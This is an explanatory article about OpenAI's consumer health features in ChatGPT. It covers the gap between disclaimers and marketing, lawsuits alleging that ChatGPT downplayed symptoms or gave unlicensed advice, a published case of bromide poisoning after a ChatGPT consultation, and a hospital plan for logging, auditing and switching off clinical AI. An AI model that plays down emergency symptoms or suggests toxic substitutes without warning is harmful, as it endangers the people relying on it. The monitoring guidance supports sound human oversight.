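When OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health on January 7, 2026, it wrote that the product was "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) suggested using it to understand test results, prepare for appointments and plan diet or exercise. OpenAI first offered it to a small group of users outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and Britain. On July 23 the company began releasing it to the general public in the United States as Health in ChatGPT, which can use a person's medical records and Apple Health data.

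OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) states that ChatGPT can make mistakes and does not replace professionals, but it does not repeat the sentence about diagnosis and treatment. Executives repeated the restriction when they briefed reporters, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*.

The promotion goes somewhat further than the restriction allows. Information Age's *Would you trust ChatGPT with your medical data* reports that OpenAI's marketing in January showed people asking for ways to relieve symptoms. The July announcement quotes a user named Blake, who has several overlapping conditions and says ChatGPT "helped connect those pieces into a clear timeline". This is a reasonable use, but MD Anderson's Watson system did badly at working out when treatments took place, and Blake's satisfaction can't show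 whether ChatGPT got the dates right.

People were asking ChatGPT about symptoms long before it had a health feature, according to Axios' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Health tools spark safety debate* (2026). OpenAI knows this and trains and tests its models to recognise when someone needs urgent care. This is responsible, because a person with chest pain will not stop to read the product's intended use. It also means that the product helps people decide whether to see a doctor, however the announcement describes it.

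Intended use helps determine whether software is legally a medical device. FDA rules let the agency infer that use from a product's advertising and design, so a disclaimer doesn't settle the question. For a clinic considering whether to recommend the product to patients, the evidence matters more than the legal answer. Tests of how well ChatGPT explains a laboratory report, for example, can't show whether it tells people with an emergency to go to hospital.

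A test can also miss the parts of a product where people use it. Among people with access to the January version, more than 70 percent of health conversations took place outside the dedicated health space, so testing only that space would have missed most of them. OpenAI responded by letting ChatGPT use connected health information in any conversation, with the user's permission. This is more convenient and may prevent some mistakes, such as recommending an unsuitable restaurant to someone with a food allergy. But it also spreads health advice across the whole product, so testers now have to include everyday questions, such as those about dinner or weekend plans.

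The connected records can also be wrong. OpenAI warns that they may still list a drug the patient has stopped taking. At the July launch, free users of "Health in ChatGPT" got GPT-5.5 Instant and paying users could get GPT-5.6 Sol, so the quality of the answers could also have depended on whether the user paid.

Courts may have to decide who is responsible when people use a chatbot in ways its maker disclaims. Scott Winters, a 55-year-old from Florida, sued OpenAI the day before the July launch. He alleges that an older model, ChatGPT 4o, played down his symptoms, according to CBS News' *Florida man sues OpenAI after ChatGPT's guidance lands him in the hospital* (2026). A pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, then nearly killed him. CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026) reports that his suit accuses the company of practising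 medicine without a licence. Another man alleges that ChatGPT broke California law by advising him on mental health treatment, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis*. These are allegations, and Winters's claim about an older model is not evidence about the newer ones.

### The man who replaced salt with bromide

A 60-year-old man came to an American emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. He had read that table salt (sodium chloride) was bad for him and, after consulting ChatGPT, had replaced it for three months with sodium bromide bought online. Bromide builds up in the body and can cause paranoia and hallucinations. His blood contained 1,700 milligrams of bromide per litre, while the upper limit of the normal range is 7.3. He spent three weeks in hospital and recovered. Eichenberger, Thielke and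 Van Buskirk described his case in *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

The evidence that the man was poisoned with bromide is excellent, but the evidence for ChatGPT's part in it is much weaker, because the doctors never saw his conversation. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 themselves what could replace chloride, the answer included bromide. It also included a note that the context mattered, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. Bromide can replace chloride in some cleaning products, so the man may have received a correct answer about chemistry and applied it to his diet. Or his conversation may have made it clear that he was asking about food.

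A single report like this can show that a kind of harm is possible, and it gives testers a question to try. They can ask each new version of the model about replacing chloride, first without context and then as part of a conversation about cutting down on salt. If the model suggests bromide in the second case, it has a dangerous fault, regardless of what happened to this patient.

The report can't show how often such harm occurs. OpenAI says more than 300 million people ask ChatGPT about health each week. If one in ten million of them were seriously harmed as a result, that would be 30 people a week, or about 1,560 a year. Most of these cases would never appear in a medical journal, since a doctor would have to ask about the chatbot, make the connection and write it up. So a handful of published cases is consistent with the harm being either very rare or fairly common. Blake's good experience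 likewise can't show how often the product helps people.

Clinics can't log what patients type into a chatbot at home, so doctors can make the next report more useful by asking patients whether they consulted one and, if so, requesting a copy of the conversation with its date.

### Monitoring a system that staff use

A hospital has far more control over its own systems. Before staff begin using one, it should set up five things.

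First, the hospital should log every answer with the exact version of the model, settings, instructions and documents that produced it. The log should also include the patient data the software received, the words it displayed and what the clinician did next. Otherwise investigators will have to do what the doctors in the bromide case did, and try to reconstruct an answer by putting a different question to another version of the model. These records contain private information, so the hospital needs rules for who may read them and how long to keep them.

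Second, specialists should regularly read a random sample of answers. Suppose a system makes severe errors in 2 percent of cases and the specialists recognise every one they read. If they read 50 answers a month, they have a 64 percent chance of seeing at least one error in the first month and a 95 percent chance within three months. That is slow, so they should also check cases where trouble is more likely, such as advice that a doctor rejected or that involves drugs with boxed warnings. The hospital has to count those cases separately, because including them would make the overall error rate look too high.

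The third job is to repeat a fixed set of tests after each update, before clinicians receive it, because an update that fixes advice on lung cancer can worsen advice on something else. The tests should include past failures, such as the bleeding patient, and the hospital should keep the set secret from the supplier. Staff should run each case several times. If a model answers a case dangerously one time in five, a single run has a 20 percent chance of revealing the problem, while five runs have a 67 percent chance.

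The test's correct answers need updating too, or a system with outdated advice could still score 100 percent. One doctor in each specialty should watch for changes in the guidelines, correct the test the same week and check how long the supplier takes to update the system. If the supplier can't do so quickly, the software can at least display a notice that its advice on the affected disease is out of date.

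Fourth, the supplier should report incidents to every customer, including dangerous answers that a doctor caught in time. In July 2017 IBM could have sent hospitals using Watson a two-sentence warning that it might recommend bevacizumab for patients with serious bleeding and that doctors should check. That would have protected patients long before a new release was ready. Suppliers may reasonably worry that unconfirmed reports will alarm customers, but they can label those reports as unconfirmed and correct them later.

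The law already requires some reporting for regulated devices. American manufacturers generally have 30 days to tell the FDA about deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions that could cause them. In Europe the usual limit for a serious incident is 15 days, or 10 if a patient has died. The American duty does not cover software that falls outside the definition of a device, so the hospital has to put an equivalent in its contract. The hospital should also report its own findings to the supplier and ask for proof that other customers received them.

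The hospital should name a doctor who can switch the system off, with a deputy for nights and weekends. Neither should need permission from the supplier or the person who championed the purchase. They should also be able to turn off advice on one disease and leave the rest running. If the software recommends a drug that the patient should not be given according to the drug's label, the doctor or deputy should turn off that type of advice the same day and keep it off until a repaired version passes the hospital's tests.

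Switching the system off creates problems, especially at a hospital like Songdo, where no cancer specialist could take over. Such a hospital needs to arrange for specialists elsewhere to help before it starts using the software. It should also practise working without the system for a day to check whether it can reach them.
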